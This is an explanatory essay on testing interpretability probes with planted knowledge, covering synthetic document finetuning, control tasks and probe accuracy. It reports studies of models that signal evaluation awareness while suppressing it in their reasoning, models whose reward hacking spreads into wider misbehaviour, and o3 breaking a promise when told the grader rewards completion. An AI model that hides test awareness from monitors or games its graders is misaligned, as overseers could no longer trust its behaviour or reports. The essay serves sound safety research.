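# Testing probes with planted knowledge before concluding that a model lacks it

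## Why a search that finds nothing needs a known positive

Testing with planted knowledge helps researchers judge how much to trust a search of an AI model's internals that finds nothing. An experimenter trains known facts into a model, searches it with the tools an auditor would use, and counts how often the facts turn up. Laboratory scientists call this kind of check a positive control. Before trusting a test strip that shows no lead in tap water, a chemist dips another strip in water known to contain lead.

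Suppose a developer trains a language model only on chemistry, hoping it will learn nothing about people, and an auditor wants to know whether the model represents what a person believes. She writes several hundred short stories in which Anna puts a flask in a cupboard and Ben moves it, sometimes while Anna watches and sometimes after she has left. She records the model's internal state as it processes each story, and trains a small classifier to tell from that state whether Anna is right about where the flask is. On new stories, the classifier scores 50%, no better than chance.

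The auditor could get the same score whether the model has no concept of belief or has one that she missed. She might have missed it because she looked at the wrong layer, because her classifier was too simple for the way the model stores the concept, or because the stories were so unlike chemistry papers that the concept never became active.

### Why build a model that knows nothing about people

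Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argued for trying to build AI without human models, by which they mean anything in a system that predicts or imitates human preferences, thinking or behaviour. Their central example is an AI that designs the transit system for a new city. Its developers first test it on made-up cities and judge the designs themselves. If the AI has learned what people approve of, a design may look good because it is good or because it suits the people judging it, and the developers cannot easily tell which, since they have only their own judgement to go on. If the AI has learned about traffic but nothing about people, a good-looking design is better evidence of a good design. Kumar and Garrabrant call this an independent audit. Human modelling weakens the audit by raising the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement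 that checks them, which means that knowing one tells you more about the other.

They also worry about bugs. They think a design that models people is close to one that manipulates them, because a system with a good psychological model can work out which mistakes its overseers will make. A bug that flips the sign of the system's objective also does less harm if the objective concerns abstract puzzles than if it concerns what people want.

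By 2021 Garrabrant had come to base the case on oversight. It is hard for an overseer to distinguish harmless thinking about people from manipulative thinking about people. If all thinking about people is forbidden, the overseer only has to distinguish it from thinking about physics, which is easier. But this argument depends heavily on inspection, since someone has to look inside the model and correctly conclude that it isn't thinking about people.

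Rohin Shah, a DeepMind safety researcher who debated the point with Garrabrant, thought the restriction gave up too much. When people give a system feedback on how it reaches its answers, and not only on the answers, they put information about people into it. A developer who keeps that information out loses this kind of oversight, which Shah expected to work well enough to prevent manipulation. He guessed that one leading plan built on human feedback was over a hundred times more likely to succeed. He granted that a science-only system might be safer while it was only somewhat smarter than people, but he worried that much stronger systems could seek resources, start learning about people to get them, and learn fast. If he is right about that, a developer has to keep checking for knowledge of people.

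The model may also have picked up the knowledge without anyone intending it. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract tasks leak a little information about the people who set them. A chemistry corpus probably leaks more than most puzzles, because papers record what earlier chemists believed, who disagreed with them and how the dispute ended. So the auditor has no strong reason to assume in advance that there was nothing to find.

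Proposals of this type are still being made. *Thoughts on Human Models* was about knowledge of people, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a question-answering system, the Scientist AI, that would have no situational awareness, which is roughly the knowledge that it is an AI model and of the circumstances in which it runs. Developers have also practiced keeping a subject out of a model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered documents on a stand-in for biological-weapons knowledge out of a training corpus and trained models from scratch on the rest. A domain-restricted model is one trained so that it should lack knowledge of people, minds or itself, whether or not it actually does.

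### What a probe measures

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list layer by layer. A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains on activations to detect a chosen property. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which the auditor's classifier could have been. It computes a weighted sum of the activations h, w·h + b, and outputs yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. The experimenter fits the weights w and the offset b on examples with known labels, then tests the probe on new examples.

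A probe needs a label, so the auditor has to decide beforehand that she is looking for belief. A feature search does without one. Its usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of a large learned dictionary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard recipe. An encoder E turns h into a much longer list z, a decoder D rebuilds h from z, and training minimises

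‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = E(h).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, whose weight λ the experimenter sets, penalises the total size of the entries in z and so pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and name it. An auditor of the chemistry model would search the dictionary for features related to people, but she could miss the knowledge there too. One known fault is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire because a narrower one has taken over its direction.

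To measure how often a search misses knowledge that a model has, the experimenter needs cases with known answers. In a hypothetical example, she trains a different fact about people into each of 40 copies of a model, and gives another 40 copies similar training without such a fact.

| | Probe reports the fact | Probe reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact planted | 28 (hits) | 12 (misses) | 40 |
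| No fact planted | 2 (false alarms) | 38 (correct silences) | 40 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases containing the knowledge in which the probe detects it, here 28 out of 40, or 70%. Specificity is the share of cases without the knowledge in which the probe correctly reports nothing, here 38 out of 40, or 95%. Suppose a worse probe has the same specificity but finds only 2 of the 40 planted facts. It reports nothing in 38 cases out of 40 whether the fact is there or not, so a report of nothing doesn't help tell which is true. An auditor who had only the bottom row would see the 95% specificity and think the probe was excellent.

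Both rates depend on where the experimenter sets the threshold. A lower threshold catches more planted facts but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random planted case above a random unplanted one, with ties counting as half. If three planted cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three unplanted ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the planted case scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

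### Controls for a finding and controls for a null

A high score can mislead as well. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried that a probe with enough capacity learns the task itself, whatever the model has encoded. They trained probes to label parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same probes on a nonsense version of the task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a randomly drawn tag, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the hidden-layer probe, so the hidden-layer probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo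 encodes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this design, though not to baselines in general. In the random task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, while in English it can be either, so the best strategy is pure memorisation and the task is not much like language. Random-label tasks guard against being misled by a probe that succeeds, so they don't help the auditor, whose probe failed. The usual fixes for low selectivity might even hurt her, because a smaller hidden layer gives a probe less capacity to memorise but perhaps also less capacity to pick up a concept that the model stores in a complicated way.

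Further training of any sort shifts a model's activations, so a probe may pick out the planted copy by traces of the training rather than by the planted fact. To measure such false alarms, the experimenter trains a sham copy of the host model (the model that receives the planted knowledge) in the same way, on matched documents without the target knowledge, and counts how often the search gives a positive result there. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how deeply models believe implanted facts, took a related precaution by including implanted true facts when training a probe to detect implanted false ones. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to recognise features of synthetic data.

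In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) wanted to tell from a model's activations whether it had seen a benchmark's questions during training. In simulations with no contamination, one natural scoring method gave false-alarm rates from 3% to 99%, depending on the size of the analyst's control set. The only exact remedy Braun offers is to split a pool of items at random before training, inject one half and withhold the other, which an experimenter who plants knowledge can do.

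The auditor still does not know how to interpret her 50%. According to Braun's summary of the consensus on probing, a negative result is weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that a linear probe could not decode the property at the chosen point. Barez and colleagues give a similar warning about features that seem to be missing from a model. She needs a positive control, a test case that certainly contains what she is looking for. If her method fails there too, her null result on the chemistry model is no evidence that the model lacks it.

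In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) describes a detection–absence asymmetry: a failed detection is evidence about the instrument and the cases tested, but does not by itself show that the target is absent. Sion searched a language model's activations, recorded before it answered, for signs of where an unchosen path would have led. Accuracy was 0.521, against a chance level of 0.5 (p = 0.18). The positive controls had passed, which showed that the apparatus worked, but Sion still declined to conclude that the model had no such representation. That seems right, since a working apparatus can still be too weak to detect a particular signal.

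Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, combined versions of all these controls to study whether language models can report that someone has altered their activations. Eight open-weight models could not, and their reports separated real alterations from sham runs with an AUC of about 0.5007. To check that the test could detect this ability, Ferrara finetuned a model to make exactly this report. It correctly classified all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials, on alterations absent from its training. Linear probes also found the alterations in the activations, with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, and 200 refits on shuffled labels never matched those scores. These controls make the null result far more informative than the AUC alone. But a positive control that scores 100% is an easy one, so it doesn't establish the test's detection limit, the faintest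 signal it could still catch.

### The procedure in five steps

Put together, these controls give a procedure that the auditor of the chemistry model could follow.

1. Plant. Train known facts of the relevant kind into a host model, usually by synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that all presuppose the fact. Train sham copies alongside.
2. Confirm by behaviour. Check that the host now answers and acts as a model with that knowledge would. Otherwise a miss may only mean that the planting failed.
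3. Search blind. Give the copies to someone who does not know which of them carry planted knowledge, or what it is. A searcher who knows can pick the layer and the examples to suit, and a real auditor has no such help.
4. Compute the detection rate, meaning sensitivity on the planted copies, and report it with the specificity on the sham copies.
5. Apply that rate to the unplanted model, where the search found nothing.

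Confirming that the knowledge was planted is difficult. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that checking whether synthetic documents changed a model's beliefs is essentially the same problem as finding out what any model believes, and that a model may only be acting as if the documents were true. This problem is manageable if the auditor wants to know whether the information is in the model, but serious if she wants to know whether the model believes it.

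The fifth and last step is the weakest. Another laboratory can repeat the first four steps and check the numbers, but the fifth applies the measured sensitivity to a model for which nobody knows the right answer. This relies on the transfer assumption, which is that unplanted knowledge is as easy to detect as planted knowledge. Thousands of documents that repeat one fact may leave a clearer trace than scattered remarks across a whole training run. In that case, a sensitivity of 70% on planted facts would overstate how well the search detects unplanted knowledge.

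No study published by early December 2026 appears to run all five steps on social or self-related knowledge. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) came closest in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, which targeted a model's recognition that someone is testing it. They finetuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are under evaluation. Further training then suppressed mentions of evaluation and the sign in the model's reasoning. The model mostly learned the behaviour. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers by default and in 94.3% when the system prompt announced an evaluation. When the prompt said there was no evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset they tried it on.

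Donnelly and colleagues built their detectors on the original model, so that none of them could exploit the meaning of the sign. The best of ten linear probes reached a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. The Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into vocabulary, reached 0.717, and Activation Oracles, copies of the model finetuned to answer questions about activations, reached 0.632. Scores varied widely between benchmarks. The best probe scored 0.794 on ordinary user conversations but 0.512, or chance, on a benchmark made for studying evaluation awareness. If any of these tools found nothing in another model, that would be weak evidence that the model cannot tell a test from real use.

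The study stopped before step five, and its host model was general-purpose rather than domain-restricted. It also planted less knowledge than it may seem to, because Qwen3.5-27B could already recognise many test questions and the synthetic documents gave it a way to signal that it did. That suits a benchmark for detectors, but the auditor of the chemistry model would have to put knowledge of people into a model that is supposed to have none, and then see whether her probe could find it.

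## How knowledge is planted and how to check that it took

Most experimenters who plant facts in language models follow a method that Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested at length in *Believe It or Not*. Their running example is teaching a model that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Planting a falsehood is useful because a model that gives the wrong figure almost certainly learned it from the experimenter.

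### From one fact to 40,000 documents

The experimenter starts with a universe context, a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact holds, including background, supporting reasoning and consequences. A single sentence would leave too much open. If the experimenter wrote only that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the documents might contradict each other about the length of a year on Earth.

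A language model then lists types of document, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, proposes ideas for each type, and writes each idea out in full. Donnelly and colleagues used 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, for a total of 33,000 ideas, and had a model write one to ten documents for each idea.

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of this variety by keeping the corpus at 40,000 documents and changing the number of distinct prompts used to generate them, down to plain paraphrases of the universe context. More variety made little difference to how the host answered direct questions about the fact, but it greatly improved the host's use of the fact in other contexts. An experimenter who asked only direct questions would therefore miss that paraphrases teach the host to use the fact less well elsewhere.

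Next, a model criticises and revises every document. First drafts may contradict the universe context, hint at the fact without stating it, or contain unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". When Slocum and colleagues revised a poor set of documents, removing contradictions and vagueness substantially strengthened the planted belief. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect, and replacing invented institutions with famous ones made no difference. One round of revision helped, but a second brought no further improvement.

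Training on 40,000 documents about one subject can make a model bring it up everywhere. After Slocum and colleagues planted a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, the model could mention the drug to someone asking about careers in healthcare policy. To counter this, they mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents and put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document. Training ignores the model's predictions of the tag, so the model learns to continue from the tag without learning to produce it. It absorbs the documents but tends to talk about their subject only when it sees the tag. Without these remedies, the planted fact would be unusually prominent in the model and too easy for a search to find.

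The last step is finetuning, usually by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The original weights W stay fixed, and training adjusts only a correction made of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

If W is a d × d matrix, B is d × r and A is r × d, where r is the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. With d = 8,192 and r = 64, the correction has about 1 million adjustable numbers, against 67 million in W. Training therefore takes less compute and can change the host in fewer ways. Even a rank-1 correction can hold a fact. One pass over the documents worked much less well at rank 1 than at rank 64, but ten passes at rank 1 planted the belief strongly.

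Slocum and colleagues' documents averaged about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a full corpus had about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate. The planted belief typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though implausible facts needed more.

### Prompts and edited weights

A quicker way to give a model a fact is to state it in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Slocum and colleagues had a model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the best. Another quick way is to edit the weights directly. For this they used AlphaEdit, which looks for the layer that stores an association and rewrites it there, so that "the capital of France" leads to "Rome" instead of "Paris". This suits short facts, but to use it on a whole universe context, they had to cut the text into single sentences. A sentence like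 "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is too short to identify the amendment, while a longer one blurs the representation that the method edits.

They compared the methods on 24 facts in four classes of plausibility.

| Class | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
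| After the cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

Some tests checked whether the model used the fact when it wasn't asked about it directly. In a downstream task, the model that had learned the false baking temperature might write code for a smart oven. A question about causal implications might be about safety rules in commercial bakeries. A Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a few assumptions, might be about a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Other tests challenged the fact, for example by having a second model argue against it over four turns of debate.

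Both the prompted models and the models trained on documents used the planted facts in tasks and indirect reasoning, although they did worse in the tasks when the facts were egregious. The edited models mostly failed. Under pressure, the prompted models often abandoned the fact, while the document-trained models usually kept it and sometimes defended it. Egregious facts were again less robust. One model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

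Scores for events after the cutoff are harder to interpret. The real events were surprising, so even the untrained model tended to prefer the false versions. On open questions, the untrained model also declined to answer about half the time, compared with 20% for the trained model, and the scores exclude these refusals.

Most facts about people would contradict nothing the auditor's chemistry model had learned, which should make them easier to plant. Across the 24 facts, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted much of the variation in planting success, with r² near 0.6 on most measures.

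An experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) also suggests that adding a link is easier than replacing one. Models that learn to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in their scoring instead of doing the task, can start behaving badly in unrelated ways. To try to prevent this, Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model passed the behavioural tests, including debate. But after further training taught it to reward hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for reward-hacking models that had never seen the documents. Giving the model a similar message in its prompts during that training did prevent the wider misbehaviour. In another test, the documents tied reward hacking to particular ethical stances, a link the model did not already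 have, and the later training spread those stances as intended.

Passing a behavioural test does not show that planted knowledge works like ordinary knowledge in every respect, but the auditor mainly needs to know that the model contains the information.

### When a model recalls a fact but does not use it

Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe a common failure in which their models could recall a planted fact when asked about it but did not use it in tasks where it mattered. To make facts more prominent, they dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web documents. They also saw large improvements when they wrote documents closer to the test. For instance, if the test involves rewriting TypeScript code, a document about what regulators want from people rewriting TypeScript may work better than one about what regulators want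 in general.

An auditor should be careful with that advice, because documents that resemble her test stories may make the planted knowledge easier to activate and therefore easier to find with a probe. She cannot give unplanted knowledge the same advantage, because she does not know which papers the chemistry model might have learned about people from.

Højmark and Scheurer also found that the model writing their synthetic documents kept reusing the name "Sarah Chen", which appeared 439,000 times. In a study of knowledge about people, a probe could score well by recognising that name. They fixed this by giving the model a list of things to avoid and putting random names in its instructions.

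Højmark and Scheurer also report that, with the total number of tokens fixed, three passes over a smaller set of documents gave the best recall in several experiments. In one model, between 2% and 10% of answers trailed off into gibberish after training. An experimenter should count such answers separately, since they are poor evidence about whether the model learned the fact. Højmark and Scheurer recommend checking the model at several points during training, which also shows whether more documents might help.

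Training a model separately on each fact takes a lot of compute. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would accept any fact placed in a special part of its prompt. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact preceding each document, and then gave the model facts it had never seen. They measured how often it acted on the new fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The method remained weaker than ordinary document training when a user pushed back. Using more than about 100 documents per fact helped little. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32.

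Putting a fact in the prompt would let an auditor switch it on and off without changing the weights. But the fact would appear in the model's activations because the model had just read it. A probe that found it there might still miss the same fact stored in the weights, so this method is a poor positive control for her search. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model believes facts about its own situation, because it might only be going along with the prompt.

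### Facts about people and about models

Invented people are easy to generate in large numbers. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) uses 400 of them, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. It states these four facts in all 24 possible orders, giving 9,600 short biographies, so that the model can't rely on the order. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) draws on 160 million possible names and gives each person a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major and an employer.

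A person's salary is a fairly shallow piece of social knowledge. A model can store it much as it stores a compound's boiling point, so finding planted salaries is little evidence that a probe would find knowledge of what people believe or want. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) came a little closer to planting that kind of knowledge. Besides biographies, they inserted conversations written to reflect invented personalities, under random usernames. Even small models trained on these conversations revealed traits of the speakers. A chemistry model might similarly learn about authors from papers that never describe them.

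Claims about psychology are rarer. Two of Slocum and colleagues' 24 facts were about psychology: that children dream only in black and white until they are three or four, and that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios. Their averages combine these two with other subtle falsehoods, such as the one about Roman concrete, so they don't show whether claims about psychology are harder to plant.

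Several studies have planted facts about how a model is trained or graded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow what they think their grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on matched sets of documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

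Their documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, never how AI models behaved. If the documents had described that behaviour, a model might have copied it without using the planted fact. The same rule would help an auditor who plants facts about the host itself.

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) also planted facts about evaluation in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They trained a model on documents saying that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) to Python code when under evaluation but not in real use. They then reinforced the habit with further training, much as Donnelly and colleagues later did with the section sign.

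All these hosts were general-purpose models, which matters more when the planted facts are about the model itself than when they are biographies. Højmark and colleagues expected their documents to work because a capable model already has concepts of its user, its developer and its grader. A model trained only on chemistry may have none of these concepts, so it could learn that a grader prefers short answers but treat the grader as a laboratory instrument.

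### Planting a concept

The false baking temperature links cakes, ovens and temperatures, all of which the model already knows about. But to understand false belief, a model has to keep track of what each person has seen, even when the people and situations were absent from its training. In the auditor's stories, for example, Anna looks for the flask where she last saw it, even if Ben has since moved it, and planting more facts about Anna would not be enough to teach the model to track beliefs in general.

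A model may also pass a standard test without having the concept it is meant to test. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Tomer Ullman altered a classic problem in which someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and wrongly expects chocolate. In Ullman's version the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. In many of his examples, GPT-3.5 solved the original problem but failed the altered one, perhaps because it had learned how such stories usually end.

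The auditor can guard against the host learning only that "people look in the old place" by planting some stories where Anna watches the move through a window, or where Ben phones to tell her about it. The behavioural check should then use variations the host has never seen, such as Anna seeing the flask through a glass cupboard door. A host that has learned only the simple rule will get that answer wrong.

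It is unclear whether synthetic documents can plant such a concept in a host that lacks it. Slocum and colleagues list their focus on isolated facts as a limitation. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) is also discouraging, although that study used reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards rather than documents. A host might learn to repeat "people act on what they last saw" and never apply it. If so, the experimenter has no positive control for false belief, and she can't use her detection rate for salaries instead.

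### A worked design

Suppose the auditor uses a copy of her chemistry-only model as the host. She writes 80 items, 20 in each of four classes, and randomly selects half of each class for planting, which gives her 40 planted items and 40 withheld ones.

| Class | Example of an item | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Person facts | Tomas Verrin, an invented glassblower, is afraid of dogs | Does he cross a street to avoid a dog or a tram? |
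| Psychological regularities | People judge sour drinks to be colder than sweet ones (invented) | Which of two equally cold drinks will tasters call colder? |
| False-belief reasoning | Someone who reads an outdated note acts on it | What does she do if she has also seen the correction? |
| Facts about the model | Its graders give higher scores to short answers | Which of two answers scored higher? |

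Random selection stops her from planting the most vivid items and withholding the dull ones, which would make the probe look better than it is. Braun pointed out that the selection also has to happen before training. In the nearest large-scale precedent, Wei and colleagues randomly assigned texts to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data, and trained matching models without the insertions. However, they were studying memorisation, and their models were not restricted to one domain.

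The auditor also assigns doses at random. In each class, three items get 400 documents, four get 4,000 and three get 40,000. If the host behaves like Slocum and colleagues' model, the low dose should usually be too small, the middle one should fall where belief starts to appear, and the high one should usually work. She should run a small pilot first, because *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* reports that learning can change abruptly with the training mixture. She needs 548,800 documents in total, or about 274 million tokens, which would cost about $1,100 to generate at the price Slocum and colleagues paid.

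She has to change one part of the recipe, the 40,000 web documents, and should use chemistry papers instead. The web documents would be full of people arguing, hoping and making mistakes, so they would teach the host much more about people than she intended.

The synthetic documents cause a similar problem. A news story about Tomas's fear of dogs might include a worried neighbour and a sister who lies to protect him. After training, a probe might respond to this general knowledge of people rather than to the planted fact.

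The sham copy therefore needs documents with the same names, formats and lengths, but no consistent fact to learn. Tomas could fear dogs in one document, heights in another and nothing in a third. Sour drinks could seem colder in half the documents and warmer in the rest. In the false-belief stories, people could look in the old and new places equally often, whatever they had seen. For facts about the model, graders could prefer short answers in half the documents and long ones in the other half.

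The sham copy would still learn something about people in general. To measure false alarms when testing whether a model knows anything about people at all, the auditor would need another copy trained only on extra chemistry papers.

She can also use the withheld items to measure false alarms. There is a false alarm if the probe indicates that the host knows something about an invented person who never appeared in its documents. This doesn't work for false belief, because a host that really learned the concept from ten kinds of mistake should also understand the ten kinds she withheld. Success on those would be good evidence that it had learned more than a pattern, but she couldn't then use them as examples of missing knowledge. For false belief, she has to measure false alarms in the sham copy.

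If she has the resources, she could also train a second host with the planted and withheld halves swapped. Each item would then be planted in one host and missing from the other, so an item that was naturally easy to detect would not favour either half.

### Items that fail the behavioural check

A chemistry-only model probably can't hold a debate about Tomas, so the auditor can instead give it an unfinished passage and compare the probabilities it assigns to two endings. Suppose she writes 20 passages per item and requires the right ending to be more probable in at least 15. A model choosing at random would pass an item about 2% of the time, so roughly one of 40 items would pass by chance. She can run the same check on the sham copy to see whether the answers can be guessed from the passages alone.

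Suppose 28 of the 40 planted items pass the check, and the host model has learned all 28. Of the 12 that fail, it has learned eight weakly and four not at all, but the researcher doesn't know this split.

| Behavioural check | Planted items | Items the host has learned | Learned items the probe finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 28 | 28 | 24 |
| Failed | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 36 | 26 |

The host learned only 36 of the 40 items, and the probe detected 26 of them, so its true sensitivity is 72%. If she counts every undetected item as a miss, she gets 26 out of 40, or 65%, which is too low because the probe was correct to report nothing for the four items the host never learned.

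Dropping all 12 failures gives her 24 out of 28, or 86%, which is too high because it excludes eight items that the host did learn, only two of which the probe found. Knowledge too weak to affect behaviour is probably also harder to find in activations, so dropping these items tends to inflate the probe's score. They may also be the items most like her real target, since she would have little need for a probe if the original chemistry model showed knowledge of people in its behaviour.

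She could try harder to bring out the missing knowledge with different passages or earlier checkpoints. She could also train the host and the sham copy on a few more documents about a failed item. If the host learned the item much faster than the sham copy, the host had probably kept something from the first round. But she should not use the probe to decide which items the host learned, because if every failed item that the probe missed counted as unlearned, she could never find a failed item that the host had learned and the probe had missed.

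When doubt remains, she should report both the 65% and the 86%, along with the number of failures at each dose. Using all 40 items also keeps the planted and withheld groups comparable, because she chose at random which items to plant. Once she drops the 12 planted items that failed, the groups are no longer comparable, because she can't tell which withheld items would have failed too. Researchers running clinical trials often keep patients in their assigned groups for the same reason, even if some never take the drug.

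## How the way a fact is stored decides whether a probe can read it

A model can memorise a planted fact perfectly, and a probe may still be unable to read it. This finding comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and the city where the employer is based. Each person had one six-sentence biography, which gave one attribute per sentence in that order and the name only in the first sentence. They randomly chose each sentence's wording from about 50 options. They also chose every attribute at random except the employer's city, so knowing where Anya Briar Forger studied doesn't help predict that she works for Meta.

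They trained a small GPT-2-style model, with 124 million parameters, only on these biographies. After about 540 passes, it predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. They then finetuned it on half of the people to answer questions such as which company Anya worked for. When tested on the other half, it got 9.7% of the answers right, and more than half of those were birth dates, the attribute that came straight after the name. A model five times larger, trained for 1,350 passes, had the same problem.

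Next, they gave each person five biographies, with new wordings and the sentences in random order. The new model trained for the same number of steps, so it still read about each person roughly 540 times. It answered 96.6% of the questions.

### P-probing and Q-probing

To find out what had changed inside the model, Allen-Zhu and Li used two kinds of probe. In P-probing (P for position), the model reads a biography, and a linear classifier predicts all six attributes from each of six positions, one just before each attribute appears, for a total of 36 prediction tasks. The model's weights stay frozen, except for a rank-2 correction to the layer that turns tokens into activations. At the first position, the model has read little more than "Anya Briar Forger was born on". If the classifier can predict her employer there, the model must have linked the employer to her name.

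In the model trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer 1–2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to 99.5%. Always guessing the most common employer would score 1.5%. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier scored 99.9% at the first position, and close to 100% on the other attributes too.

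A biography contains phrases from the training data that may help the model retrieve the attribute. Q-probing (Q for query) removes these phrases. The input is only the person's full name between a start marker and an end marker, and the classifier predicts the attribute from the last layer's activations at the end marker. Across the training sets, Q-probing accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on the questions.

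Sentence order matters because it determines what the model has read when it learns to predict the employer. If the order never changes, the model has just read Anya's birth date, birth city, university and major. Together these identify her about as well as her name does, so the model can learn that someone with that birth date and that degree works for Meta. In a shuffled biography, the employer may come first, when the model has only her name to predict it from. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation by shuffling the sentences in fixed pairs, so that the university, for example, always came before the major. The classifier predicted the second attribute of a pair much better once the model had read the first.

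They also tried rewording and reordering separately.

| Biographies per person | Employer read at first position | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 1–2% | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 5.5% | 41% |
| One, in a random order | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| One wording in five random orders | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 99.9% | 96.6% |

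Most of the 21.4% could come from biographies that begin with the employer. One shuffled biography in six does, and there the first position is the token just before the employer. A classifier that was always right on those biographies and guessed on the rest would score about 18%. In the model where the classifier reached 97.0%, it read the birth city only 58% of the time at the same position.

If the auditor probed the first model at Anya's name, she would find nothing about an employer. She might conclude that the model didn't know who employs Anya, although it could recite Anya's biography. A more flexible probe probably wouldn't help. When Allen-Zhu and Li also allowed small changes to the model's attention weights, the probe's accuracy didn't rise significantly. The auditor could find the employer by giving the model the biography's earlier sentences in their original order, but she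 wouldn't know those sentences for knowledge that nobody planted.

The order in which the training text presents a fact also matters. In a companion paper, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li asked models to name the person who had a given set of attributes. Even when the models had stored the biographies well, accuracy was close to zero unless the training text gave the attributes before the name. So a probe that can read Anya's employer from her name may not be able to read her name from her employer.

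### A host that has read nothing about people

Most people in a real corpus don't have five varied biographies. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li gave the original 100,000 people one shuffled biography each and added 100,000 others, whom they called celebrities, with five varied biographies each. They finetuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. Probes could also read the original people's attributes at earlier positions. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities' biographies to attach facts to names, and then done the same for everyone else.

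Adding the celebrities' biographies helped most when their format was similar to that of the original people's biographies. The improvement was smaller when the celebrities' sentences were shuffled but the original people's stayed in the standard order. Replacing the celebrities' biographies with text from Wikipedia and books improved the model's English, but it still struggled with questions about the original people.

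The auditor's chemistry model was trained on no text about celebrities. It may have learned from two or three papers that one chemist distrusts another's measurements, and it may recall this only after text resembling those papers. It was also trained on thousands of varied passages about benzene, from which it could have learned to attach facts to the names of compounds. It is unclear whether this would carry over to the names of people, and the result with Wikipedia gives some reason to doubt it.

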